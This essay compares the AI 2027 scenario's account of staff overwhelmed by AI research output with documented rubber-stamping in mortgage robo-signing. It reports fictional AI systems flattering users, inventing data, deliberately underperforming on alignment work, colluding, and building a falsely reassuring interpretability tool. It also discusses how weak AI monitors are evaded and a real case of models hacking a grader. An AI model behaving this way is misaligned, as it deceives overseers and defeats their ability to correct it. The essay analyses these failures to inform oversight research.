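# Human review overwhelmed by AI research output in AI 2027, compared with documented rubber-stamping

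## AI 2027 and the limits of human review

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, told as a story with dates and numbers. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to do AI research. The systems eventually produce code, experiments and results faster than the company's staff can check them, and the staff rely on reports and warnings that other AI systems write. Rubber-stamping is when someone whose job is to check work approves it without checking. The practice is much older than AI, so the scenario can be compared with real cases.

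### Origin and status

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, describes its origins in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which forecast five years of AI development and got much of it right. OpenAI hired him a year later. The post had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but he could not speculate freely in public while he worked at OpenAI. The sequel had to wait until mid-2024, when he left after a dispute that newspapers covered and founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland, who had a strong record in forecasting competitions, had written a first draft earlier that year. Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, joined them.

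The authors wrote AI 2027 as a story because nobody else had written this one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls that plenty of people talked about AI taking over, but hardly anyone had described how it would happen from beginning to end. A concrete scenario gives readers something specific to disagree with. The authors worked forward period by period until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

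AI 2027 presents its scenario as "one of many possible futures", and as a prediction rather than a recommendation. Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried to write down what they considered most likely on the large questions, such as when the change comes, whether the AI systems turn out to have the wrong goals and how far the government steps in. They then had to fill in details, each of which is improbable on its own. Lifland puts the chance of AI systems ending up with the particular goals they have in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. AI 2027 also warns that its predictions are less well supported after 2026, and that the events it places in 2027 could happen up to five times slower or faster.

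When the scenario came out, most of the team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work, other members had later ones, and Alexander suggested that people read the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In the August 2026 interview, Lifland gave later medians. Kokotajlo's was about 2030 for AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, with a 20 per cent chance of it by the end of 2027, and Lifland's own was 2034 or 2035. The interview seems to have taken place months before it was published, though, because Lifland still put Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding at 2029, while the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved it to mid-2028 in April.

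The dates have since come closer again. In mid-August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put real progress at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that this would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This revision relies heavily on METR's single estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times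 the historical rate. In the scenario, OpenBrain's staff lose their grip on the research during 2027, which the forecasters again consider a likely year for something similar.

### The plot up to the vote

OpenBrain builds each of its systems largely to speed up work on the next. In early 2026 Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress in designing better algorithms by 50 per cent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and fear of losing a race then affects every decision. Agent-3 follows in March. It writes code better than the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at once. By June most of the human staff have nothing useful left to add. Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any person, but it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Safety researchers at the company gather signs that it is sabotaging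 work that might correct its goals, but each sign has an innocent explanation. Someone leaks a memo by the researchers to the *New York Times* in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The researchers want the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027* the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which goes on to build a successor loyal to itself, and by 2030 the AI systems have killed almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company changes to a safer way of building AI, and humans remain in control.

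### What a review is for

In AI 2027, the committee has to decide whether to trust a system whose research the company's own experts can barely follow. Its members can easily vote, but they lack the knowledge that a working system of review would have given someone at the company. People tend to forget that review also informs the people who do it.

The obvious use of human review is to find errors. A second reader can catch a wrong sign in an equation or a missing line in a contract before it does harm.

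Review also makes a particular person responsible for the work. Whoever signs off vouches for it and will have to answer for it, which gives them a reason to refuse. Authors also take more care when they know that someone who can reject their work will read it.

Review also keeps people informed. An engineer who reads every calculation for a bridge may find very few mistakes, but will know which pier to worry about when the river floods. An organisation needs a few people with this kind of knowledge to decide anything for itself, and they gain it mostly as a by-product of reading the work.

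Review can find errors without helping anyone understand the work, as a spell-checker does. It can also assign responsibility without finding errors, as when a director signs reports without reading them. In AI 2027, weaker AI systems at OpenBrain keep reading the code and flagging suspicious passages, so they still find some errors, but the people who will have to vote in October understand less each month.

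### Three ways a review fails

Suppose a laboratory sends one editor sixty reports a day, and each takes half an hour to read properly. The editor can read sixteen in an eight-hour day. That is the editor's review bandwidth, the amount of work that the available people can properly check in a given time. The other forty-four reports go unread even though the editor is competent and willing, and three more editors would be enough to read them.

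A tax accountant with a free week to check two pages of advanced geometry can make sure that the equations are numbered in order, but lacks the skill to judge whether the proof works. Extra editors or a free month would not help.

A qualified lift inspector has a whole afternoon to examine one lift, but signs the certificate without looking at it. A lighter workload or more training would not help, but an unannounced second inspection might.

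The three are hard to tell apart in written records because each can leave the same signature. They can also overlap. OpenBrain's staff lack time and, as the systems improve, they also lack skill. The lack of time is the more ordinary problem, but it deserves attention because it can lead to other problems.

The editor has sixty reports to review and time to read sixteen. The honest course is to let the other forty-four wait or send them on marked "not read", but either would draw a complaint that day, while signing all sixty would not. If an unread report contains a serious mistake, it may surface weeks later in another department, or never, and by then few people will ask who approved it. So the editor signs them all, and the rest of the laboratory gets used to having its reports back the same afternoon and plans its work around that.

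After three months of this, the laboratory cuts the flow to ten reports a day. Reading them would take five hours, and the editor has eight. But the editor has already signed more than two thousand unread reports without hearing of any trouble, and could easily conclude that the reports are fine and reading them was never necessary. Colleagues would notice a return to reading only as a delay. The editor first skipped the reading for lack of time, but now skips it despite having enough time, which is the lift inspector's failure.

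### Oversight demand, oversight capacity and the oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) offer terms that fit the editor's case well, although they devised them for companies that use AI to do AI research. They define oversight as the extent to which an actor understands a research process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. By this definition, a person lacks oversight if they cannot change the process, however well they understand it, or if they can stop the work at any moment but don't know when they should.

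Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise and resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight that the process gets. Chan and colleagues define the gap by actual oversight rather than capacity because an organisation can leave its capacity unused, whether to save money or out of negligence.

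The editor's situation, in hours of reading a day, looks like this:

| Situation | Demand | Capacity | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty reports, the editor reads what there is time for | 30 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Sixty reports, the editor signs them all unread | 30 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| Ten reports, the editor still signs them all unread | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 |

In the bottom row, capacity exceeds demand, but there is still a gap. Someone who counted only staff and hours would miss it.

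Measuring oversight in hours simplifies the problem by leaving out skill and treating the need for oversight as known, though people disagree about how much checking is worth the effort. Chan and colleagues avoid that disagreement by studying what raises or lowers the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level.

They find that automating research could widen or narrow the gap. AI systems work fast, which gives people more to review, and they may make more mistakes than humans do, or mistakes that are harder to spot. If each step forward is also larger, each decision matters more. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that comes from writing it. But AI systems leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which no human employee would tolerate. They may come to make fewer errors than people,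 and better tools may help people check more. Programmers stopped writing machine instructions by hand long ago, and the software they write in modern languages is more complicated but still does roughly what they intend.

Automation could also free researchers from routine work, giving them more time for oversight. But they might spend that time making the AI systems more capable, as Chan and colleagues point out, and this would further raise the demand for oversight. *AI 2027* can be read as a story in which nearly everything goes the wrong way at once, though nothing in the definitions makes that inevitable.

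### Why a high approval rate proves little

A reviewer who accepts 98 out of 100 submissions may still be reading them carefully, so a high approval rate alone does not establish rubber-stamping.

A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because the submissions may be good. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 of a hundred submissions. If only two were faulty, a careful reviewer who caught both would have this rate. If twenty were faulty, a reviewer who skimmed and noticed only the two worst would have the same rate, but would have approved eighteen faulty submissions. A strict reviewer can even cause a high rate, since authors who expect a close reading correct their work before they submit it, or show the reviewer a draft and fix what the reviewer dislikes. A lower rate does not prove care either, since a reviewer could reach 90 per cent by rejecting every tenth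 submission without opening it.

Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the verdicts. The time between arrival and approval can show that a reviewer did not read the work, since nobody reads a forty-page contract in twelve seconds, but an hour's gap does not show that anyone spent it reading. Another method is to plant known errors among the submissions and count how many the reviewer catches. A third is to check approved work later and compare how much was faulty in what people read closely and in what they let through, which is close to one of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose.

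## What the scenario's staff read, and what they leave to AI

In early 2027, about 200 OpenBrain employees have full access to the company's most advanced AI systems. A note in *AI 2027* divides them into 140 people working on making the systems more capable, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on preparing for dangerous capabilities, 10 on alignment (preventing misaligned goals), and 10 executives. Fifty government officials also have access. Any human review of OpenBrain's most advanced research has to come from the people with this access.

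AI 2027 covers human review in scattered sentences and marginal notes rather than in a chapter of its own, and much of the detail is in appendices. Taken in order, these passages show people reading a smaller and smaller share of the research and needing more and more help to understand it.

### From double-checking to keeping up

OpenBrain's safety team starts training Agent-3 to be honest in April. The system flatters its users, covers up failures, and sometimes uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull experiments look exciting. Before the training, it occasionally invents data. The team sees fewer such incidents as the training goes on, but it would see the same decline if the system had only learned to lie better. Someone therefore has to check the work itself, and people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day.

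AI 2027 does not specify whether the work is that of one copy of Agent-3 or all 200,000. If it is one copy's work, and "several" days means three, one person would need 600,000 days to check what all the copies do in a day. If it is the work of all the copies, the whole staff would need three days to check one day's work. Even then, after a month of doing nothing else, the staff would have checked ten days' work and fallen twenty days behind.

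OpenBrain leaves most of the monitoring of Agent-3 to Agent-2. According to an appendix to *AI 2027*, Agent-3 writes so much that people could monitor only a small minority of it. The appendix also describes how a weaker system can check a stronger one. Agent-2 asks Agent-3 to run an experiment whose calculations Agent-2 cannot follow, then wipes Agent-3's memory and poses the same problem in different words. If the two answers differ, Agent-2 reports the discrepancy to a person, so people only have to look at those cases. The method would miss any falsehood that Agent-3 told both times.

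Agent-3's reasoning is also harder to read than that of earlier models, which worked through problems in written English. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese". These lists can carry more than a thousand times as much information as a word or part of a word. People cannot read them, so even researchers with unlimited time have to ask the model to translate and summarise its own thoughts.

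By June OpenBrain is running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, organised like a company with divisions and managers. The copies write and test code, add it to the shared codebase, run huge numbers of small experiments and report the results up the management chain. OpenBrain now makes about a year's progress in algorithms every month. The human researchers give broad feedback and help with the few tasks where they still add much, and without them the research would slow by half. But they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AI systems produce.

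The scenario's researchers read to keep up with the research rather than to check it. Each morning they have another week of progress to catch up on, and they work longer and longer hours, taking shifts around the clock. Often a researcher proposes an idea and immediately receives a report saying that the AI systems tested it in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The researcher could ask for the experiment and go through it, but nobody in the scenario does, and spending three days on it would mean another month of progress to catch up on.

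The staff also lose their initial scepticism about following Agent-3's advice on company strategy as its short-term decisions turn out well. But success on decisions that people can judge within weeks is weak evidence about decisions that take years to judge, and on those Agent-3 still tends to tell people what they want to hear.

Agent-4 arrives in September, and 300,000 copies of it think about 50 times as fast as people, so they experience about a year every week. The staff "can barely follow along", and AI 2027 compares their position to that of OpenBrain's board of directors. A board bases its decisions on papers that management writes. Its members can question the chief executive or reject a plan, but they are unlikely to discover by themselves what the papers leave out. By then Agent-4 also runs much of the company's daily business, including its computer security.

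### Reading in the two endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 and adjusts it until the warning signs go away. Weaker AI systems can read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it and flag some of Agent-4's lies. When people ask Agent-4 to explain the research, it says the work is too complicated for humans, then gives a needlessly confusing explanation. The alignment team can't easily reject this excuse because some of the research really is beyond human understanding, and the team has no good way of telling which parts. The team writes urgent memos, but the company is already ignoring a large number of them.

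After Agent-5 takes over in November, people can read all of the code but no longer understand it. Agent-5 also builds a tool that supposedly reveals what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test and then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The Oversight Committee feels little need to look harder, because it decided months earlier that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

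In the slowdown ending, the committee first cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory. Half a million copies then have to message each other in English, and the alignment team searches for lies using weaker models that are fast enough to read every message. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The versions' accounts contradict each other on the details. This convinces the company's leaders that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries, and they shut it down.

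The questioning takes far less reading than checking the research would, just as a detective can interview two suspects in separate rooms without having followed them all year.

OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 reasons in English, so people can generally read what it is thinking. AI systems still do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. Because OpenBrain does not fully trust them, it needs people to read and debate the experiment reports and the safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

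The arrangement lasts only a few months. By April 2028 almost a million copies of Safer-4 are working at 40 times human speed, and the alignment researchers cannot keep up. The safety case seems sound to them, but AI systems wrote most of it and most of the tests behind it. Some of the staff beg for more time, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to have the right goals, but if it had not, the staff would have found out too late.

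### What readers have to infer

*AI 2027* has no scene in which OpenBrain's engineers click "approve" on code they have not opened. It never mentions who, if anyone, has to approve the code that 250,000 copies push. If a named engineer has to approve all of it, that engineer must be rubber-stamping, since nobody could read so much. If OpenBrain has dropped the requirement, the code goes in without human review.

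AI 2027 comes closest to describing rubber-stamping in a marginal note to the race ending (note 56 in the PDF edition). OpenBrain has perhaps ten alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3, which can code experiments quickly. Human judgement is scarce, because the researchers cannot rely on Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. According to the note, trusting Agent-3's research too much was part of how they got into trouble. The note does not specify what they trusted or who approved it, but it implies that people acted on research they had not properly verified.

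Leaders approve things several times in the story, usually with some evidence in front of them. The company's executives are too easily convinced that quick fixes have made Agent-4 safe. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy after a series of demonstrations that delight the Oversight Committee. These people look at what they approve, but they lack the skill to see what is wrong with it. The only characters whose whole job is to approve things are human-like creatures, bred by the AI, who appear after the AI systems have killed almost everyone. They sit in offices looking at readouts and excitedly approve of everything.

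### How much there is to read

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For the second quarter of 2027, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimated that the leading company would run 400,000 copies at an average of 290 tokens a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the copies would produce

400,000 × 290 × 86,400 ≈ 10 trillion tokens a day.

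A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or 160,000 tokens. Reading everything would take about 63 million people.

Most of this text would be reasoning, which a reviewer might skip. For 2024, Dean assumed eight reasoning tokens for every output token. If that ratio still held in 2027, one token in nine would be output, or about 1.1 trillion a day. The ten alignment researchers could together read 1.6 million tokens a day. To cover all the output, they would need summaries about 700,000 times shorter.

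Dean guessed that in 2024 a leading company with 1,000 employees used about 800,000 tokens a day per employee to help with its own research. Under the same assumptions, one ninth of that is output, or roughly 67,000 words, which a person could read in four and a half hours. If the company still had 1,000 people reading in mid-2027, each would face nearly 7,000 days' worth of reading every day.

The calculation assumes that every copy works day and night and that all of its output is worth reading, although much of it would be failed attempts and near-duplicates. Both assumptions overstate the size of the task. The calculation also assumes that people can read code and mathematics as fast as a newspaper, for eight hours without a break or other duties, which understates it. The ratio of reasoning to output is the least reliable part, because it dates from 2024 and Agent-3 no longer reasons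 in words.

The number of copies is also uncertain. The story has 200,000 in March and 250,000 in June, whereas Dean's averages are 300,000 for the first quarter and 400,000 for the second. A critical review of *AI 2027* in *Inference Magazine* argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments holds AI research back far more than a shortage of coders does. Given the choice, the reviewer would bet on a company that ran only about 33,000 copies and used the computing power it saved for experiments. The next table keeps the speed at 290 tokens a second and varies the number of copies and of readers, from the ten alignment researchers to all 200 staff with full access.

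| Copies | Readers | Output a day, in tokens | How many times shorter the summaries must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 10 | 1.1 trillion | 700,000 |
| 250,000 | 10 | 700 billion | 435,000 |
| 33,000 | 10 | 92 billion | 57,000 |
| 400,000 | 200 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 |
| 33,000 | 200 | 92 billion | 2,900 |

In the bottom row, a 100,000-word book would come down to about 34 words, and the whole staff would do nothing but read.

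Large organisations can function with summaries this short. If a company's 100,000 employees each wrote 2,000 words a day, a chief executive who spent all day reading would need summaries about 1,700 times shorter than the original. But a company's summaries come from thousands of people who know the work, want different things and sometimes complain about each other, while OpenBrain's come from copies of one system. AI 2027 notes that the Agent-4 collective has far fewer internal factions than any human organisation, so a reader is much less likely to hear from a copy that disagrees.

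### AI monitors and what they cover

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another AI's output and tells people what looks wrong. OpenBrain builds a chain of them. When Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a copy of Agent-1 notices the unusual data transfer and alerts the company's leaders. Agent-2 monitors Agent-3, and Agent-3 monitors Agent-4. At each step the monitor is weaker than the system it watches, but the company has known it longer and has more reason to trust it.

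There are three different figures for how much the monitors in *AI 2027* read. In the main text, Agent-3 monitors go over every line of Agent-4's code. According to note 51, a marginal note to that sentence, the monitor can check one in ten forward passes if OpenBrain spends 1 per cent of its computing power on monitoring and the monitor takes a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4. A forward pass is a single run of the model, and ordinarily produces one token. Dean's figure, "a very rough heuristic", is that a monitor taking a tenth of the computing power checks about half of all tokens.

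The figures in the main text and the note may be compatible. If one token in nine is output, a monitor that covers a tenth of the passes could read nearly all of the finished code and none of the reasoning behind it. A company could then truthfully claim to monitor every line while missing most of what its AI systems do. AI 2027 does not make this argument, which relies on a ratio from 2024.

Dean's figure implies a different computing budget for monitoring. If checking a token takes a tenth of the computing power used to produce it, checking half of the tokens takes a twentieth of the computing power used for the monitored work. In the second quarter of 2027, the research copies use 6 per cent of the company's computing power and its customers use 19 per cent, so monitoring both would take 1.25 per cent. Dean's table has 3 per cent for that quarter, perhaps because it includes other kinds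 of work. Both shares are small. At the same rate per token, OpenBrain could check every token from its research copies with 0.6 per cent of its computing power.

OpenBrain can therefore have AI monitors read everything, but a monitor may not understand what it reads, and it can also raise false alarms that people have to investigate. Suppose the monitors check a million pieces of work a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand. At half an hour each, the thousand false alarms would keep more than 60 people busy full-time, and OpenBrain has 25 for security, monitoring and control combined. In the slowdown ending, companies turn out to have had AI lie detectors all along but ignored them because they gave so many false alarms.

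The chain does produce the most important warning in the story. Agent-3 tests copies of Agent-4 with random noise added to them. The noise should make the copies worse at everything, but they get better at some alignment tasks. It looks as though Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to deliberately do those tasks badly, and the noise interfered. Other tools, which pick up signs of what a model is thinking about, show Agent-4 dwelling on deception and AI takeover while it works on unrelated tasks. These findings reach the human researchers, who understand them well enough to write the memo that the *New York Times* later reports on. *AI 2027* considers it very plausible that a real company would miss such scheming altogether.

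The monitoring chain fails in November, partly because of cost. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable system. Agent-2, which is three generations behind, does most of the monitoring. Agent-4 might have kept up better, but it is colluding with Agent-5, which also designed much of the monitoring system.

### When AI monitoring keeps pace

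Cooperative AI systems help people build better monitors, which help keep the next systems cooperative. Once enough systems stop cooperating, the process can run in reverse. David Johnston built a mathematical model of this loop, which the AI research group EleutherAI published in 2026.

Johnston divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. Uncooperative labour resists oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. The pool grows by reproducing itself and through what Johnston calls leakage, which happens when people or cooperative systems produce uncooperative ones by accident. Monitoring covers a fraction of the misbehaviour equal to

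m / (m + e),

where *m* is the accumulated stock of monitors, audits and fixes, and *e* is the stock of everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see. Uncooperative systems add to *e* by finding ways to evade the monitors. It also grows whenever AI takes over more work, because there is then more to watch.

Suppose AI does all of the work and 5 of every 100 units are uncooperative, which is Johnston's central guess for today. Those 5 reproduce themselves, and about 6 per cent of the other 95 leaks, which adds another 5.9. Developers can see half of the misbehaviour and have fixed a little over half of what they see, so they stop 28 per cent of the 10.9 units. That leaves 7.8, more than the 5 at the start. Today people still do most of the work, which dilutes the effect and keeps the share steady at about 5 per cent, but the dilution fades as AI takes over.

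On the central estimates, the uncooperative share of all AI labour rises and levels off at about 25 per cent. Johnston counts anything above 10 per cent as high risk. Tripling monitoring effort or halving the leakage would keep the share below 10 per cent. If developers relied only on fixing known problems faster, they would have to fix them six times as fast to stay below that level. Even extremely fast repairs would lower the share only to about 8 per cent, because developers cannot fix problems they have not seen. Slightly worse assumptions lead to a complete takeover by uncooperative systems.

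Starting with more skilful human monitors makes no lasting difference in the model, but Johnston's assumptions guarantee this result. Human work stays constant while AI work keeps doubling, so the human share of the total shrinks towards zero, however good that work is.

Johnston also applies the model to the scenario, raising leakage to 90 per cent to represent the arrival of Agent-4. At that level, nearly everything cooperative systems build turns out uncooperative. Such a sudden change causes a visible bump in the rate of observed misbehaviour, because the new systems need time to learn how to hide it. This fits the scenario's red flags in September. Keeping the uncooperative share close to 10 per cent would then take a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and the speed of fixes. A gradual change could lead to the same takeover without an obvious bump as a warning.

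A long quiet period is also poor evidence of safety in EleutherAI's simulations. For every simulated future that ended well, another ended badly though its observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the first. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee takes comfort from the same kind of record, in which nothing bad has happened.

The specific percentages deserve little weight. Johnston bases today's observed rate of misbehaviour partly on the AI monitors that OpenAI runs over its models' reasoning, but other inputs are closer to guesses. One is that a unit of uncooperative labour does twice as much for evasion as a unit of cooperative labour does for monitoring, mainly because uncooperative systems would probably put more of their effort into the contest. Johnston had no strong reason to choose two or to rule out ten. In the model, all misbehaviour also passes itself on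 to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 per cent. The loop itself is more plausible than the numbers, and it gives a company a reason to spend heavily on monitoring early, while most of its AI systems still help.

### Would bad research show up in the results?

A sceptic could object that nobody at OpenBrain needs to read ten trillion tokens a day, because if the research were bad, the next model would be no better than the last and everyone would notice.

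For research on capability, the objection is largely right, because a model's scores show whether a new training method works. One source told the *Inference Magazine* reviewer of *AI 2027* that AI companies have to try a change to a model's design at 10 or 12 increasing sizes before they might use it in the next big training run. An invented result would probably fail at one of those sizes, even if nobody read the code. The progress that OpenBrain's staff watch on their screens in June is real.

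But results mostly show what OpenBrain measures. Agent-3 passes its honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks because researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones there and train it accordingly. On other subjects, the training rewards whatever looks honest. Agent-3 ends up honest only about things the training process can verify, so OpenBrain's measurements look most reassuring in the areas where Agent-3 behaves best.

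Alignment research has the same difficulty. Agent-5 could score well and behave politely whether a method gave it the goals OpenBrain intended or Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 also does poor work only on the small fraction of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose it. Most projects would go as well as before, so the average quality across all projects would barely change.

Measured results can mislead people about capability too. Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it, and a company already moving 50 times faster than normal can't easily tell that it could be moving faster still. Models can also score well by cheating. An appendix to *AI 2027* cites a real case in which OpenAI's researchers found that models in one of the company's training runs had hacked the grading system. They caught the models partly because "let's hack" appeared in the written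 reasoning. The scores alone would have looked like progress, and OpenBrain no longer has readable reasoning to check, because it gave that up when it built Agent-3.

Some measurements do bear on honesty. The noise test compares scores, so staff can see that something is odd without following the research. But it gives OpenBrain only circumstantial evidence, which the company's leaders have to weigh against a two-month lead over DeepCent and charts that are still going up.

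## Foreclosure papers and insurance denials signed in bulk

*AI 2027* only hints at rubber-stamping, but it has happened at American companies. When foreclosures surged after 2007, mortgage company employees signed thousands of sworn statements a month about loans they had barely looked at, a practice that became known as robo-signing. At the health insurer Cigna, company doctors refused payment for tests and procedures that software had flagged. According to internal records that reporters published in 2023, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, a figure Cigna disputes.

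### One minute per document

A mortgage servicer collects payments for the loan's owner and handles the foreclosure if the borrower stops paying. In some states, it has to go to court to foreclose. It supports its case with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swears to how much the borrower owes. If the judge accepts the affidavit, the court can decide the case without a trial, so the affidavit replaces a witness whom the borrower's lawyer could have questioned.

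Jeffrey Stephan led the team that got foreclosure documents signed at GMAC Mortgage, a large servicer. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), from a Florida case, he estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month, including affidavits, deeds and papers that transferred mortgages between companies. Over 21 eight-hour days, that would have given him one minute for each if he did nothing else. Six months later, at the time of the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), the total had fallen to between 6,000 and 8,000 a month. About 400 requests were arriving each day, which left him 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

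Stephan testified in 2010 that an affidavit for a judgment without trial took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 96 would fill an eight-hour day and 400 would take 33 hours. His estimate could be right only if such affidavits were a small part of the 400 documents. He gave the figure off the top of his head, and in the earlier deposition he had found the question too hard to answer.

Stephan said he compared the main figures in each affidavit, such as the loan balance, interest and late charges, with those on GMAC's computer system. He also looked at the borrower's name and made sure he had authority to sign. He did not read the other paragraphs or look at the attached documents, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest of the affidavit was true. His staff then took it to a notary. Stephan did not appear before the notary, although a notary had certified on one of his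 documents that he had.

Everyone who handled the affidavits could assume that somebody else had checked them. Outside law firms wrote them and filled in the figures, and Stephan's staff printed them and stamped his name on them. In 2009 he agreed that he took it at face value that his team had checked the documents, but he also testified that the team did not check the information against GMAC's system and relied on the lawyers to get it right. GMAC's own referral unit told the lawyers which company to name as the one foreclosing. Stephan believed that the lawyers also searched the property records, but he was not sure how the lawyers worked.

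As at GMAC, managers at the bank Chase signed documents in bulk. Together they signed about 18,000 a month, according to the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*, one of those managers. The investigative newsroom ProPublica collected the testimony in *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* and highlighted her explanation that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

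GMAC did not tie Stephan's pay to the number of documents he signed. He had learned the job in three days by sitting beside another team leader, with no written training materials, and he believed he was following company policy. He also testified that he had not changed how he worked since August 2009, even though the number of documents had fallen by at least a fifth. His case looks similar to that of the editor in the earlier example, who kept signing unread reports after the workload fell. But even at 6,000 documents a month, Stephan would have had only 100 seconds for each, so nobody can know whether he would have read them with enough time.

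### How the signing came to light

Stephan had admitted most of this in December 2009, but little happened for months. Thomas Cox, a lawyer for the Maine homeowner Nicole Bradbury, wanted to take the questioning further. According to a press account quoted in emptywheel's blog post *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?*, Cox had vowed to a colleague to expose GMAC's process. He questioned Stephan in June 2010, and a few weeks later he filed a court document identifying the statements in Stephan's affidavits that Stephan could not have known to be true.

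That September, GMAC's parent company, Ally, stopped evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer* reports that Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, confirmed that Stephan had signed affidavits filed in the state's courts and called the conduct a potential fraud on the court. Other servicers also slowed or halted foreclosures that autumn.

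Lawyers for a few borrowers who fought their foreclosures exposed the practice by questioning the signer under oath. The companies' own audits had missed it. A borrower who did not contest the foreclosure would have had no reason to ask how long Stephan spent on the affidavit.

### What examiners found in the files

In its defence, GMAC stressed in its announcement that foreclosure begins only after many months of missed payments (*GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, National Mortgage Professional, 2010). If so, Stephan could have signed thousands of affidavits improperly and still have been right about nearly all the borrowers.

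Federal examiners tested this in late 2010, when the Federal Reserve and three other agencies sent them to 14 servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market. They read about 2,800 foreclosure files and published their findings in April 2011. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally held the original loan documents and so had the right to foreclose.

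Some affidavits gave the wrong amount, typically by less than $500, and slightly fewer than half of these errors went against the borrower. That looks more like carelessness than a scheme to overcharge people.

A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. In some, the borrower was covered by a law that protects members of the armed forces. In others, the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or had agreed to a trial payment plan with the servicer. A signer who only compares balances is likely to miss these problems, because the balance can still be correct. A careful reading would probably have changed little for most borrowers in the sample, but it could have kept these few from losing their homes.

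The examiners warned that they could not reliably estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful. Their sample was not random, because they had chosen some files based on complaints or other criteria and the rest by their own judgement. They also did not review each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed borrowers who fell behind only because the servicer misrecorded their payments.

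Even if the sample had been random and all 2,800 borrowers in it were in default, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in 930 borrowers in foreclosure were not in default. About 2.4 million mortgages were in foreclosure at the end of 2010, so as many as nearly 2,600 households could still have been in foreclosure without being in default.

The examiners also looked at why nobody had read the documents. Servicers each handled between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosures a month, depending on their size. Most had too few people to check documents properly, much of the staff had too little training, and managers put too much weight on output and deadlines. The few internal audits missed the basic problems, so managers did not hire or train enough people as the volume rose.

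### Orders, a settlement and an unfinished review

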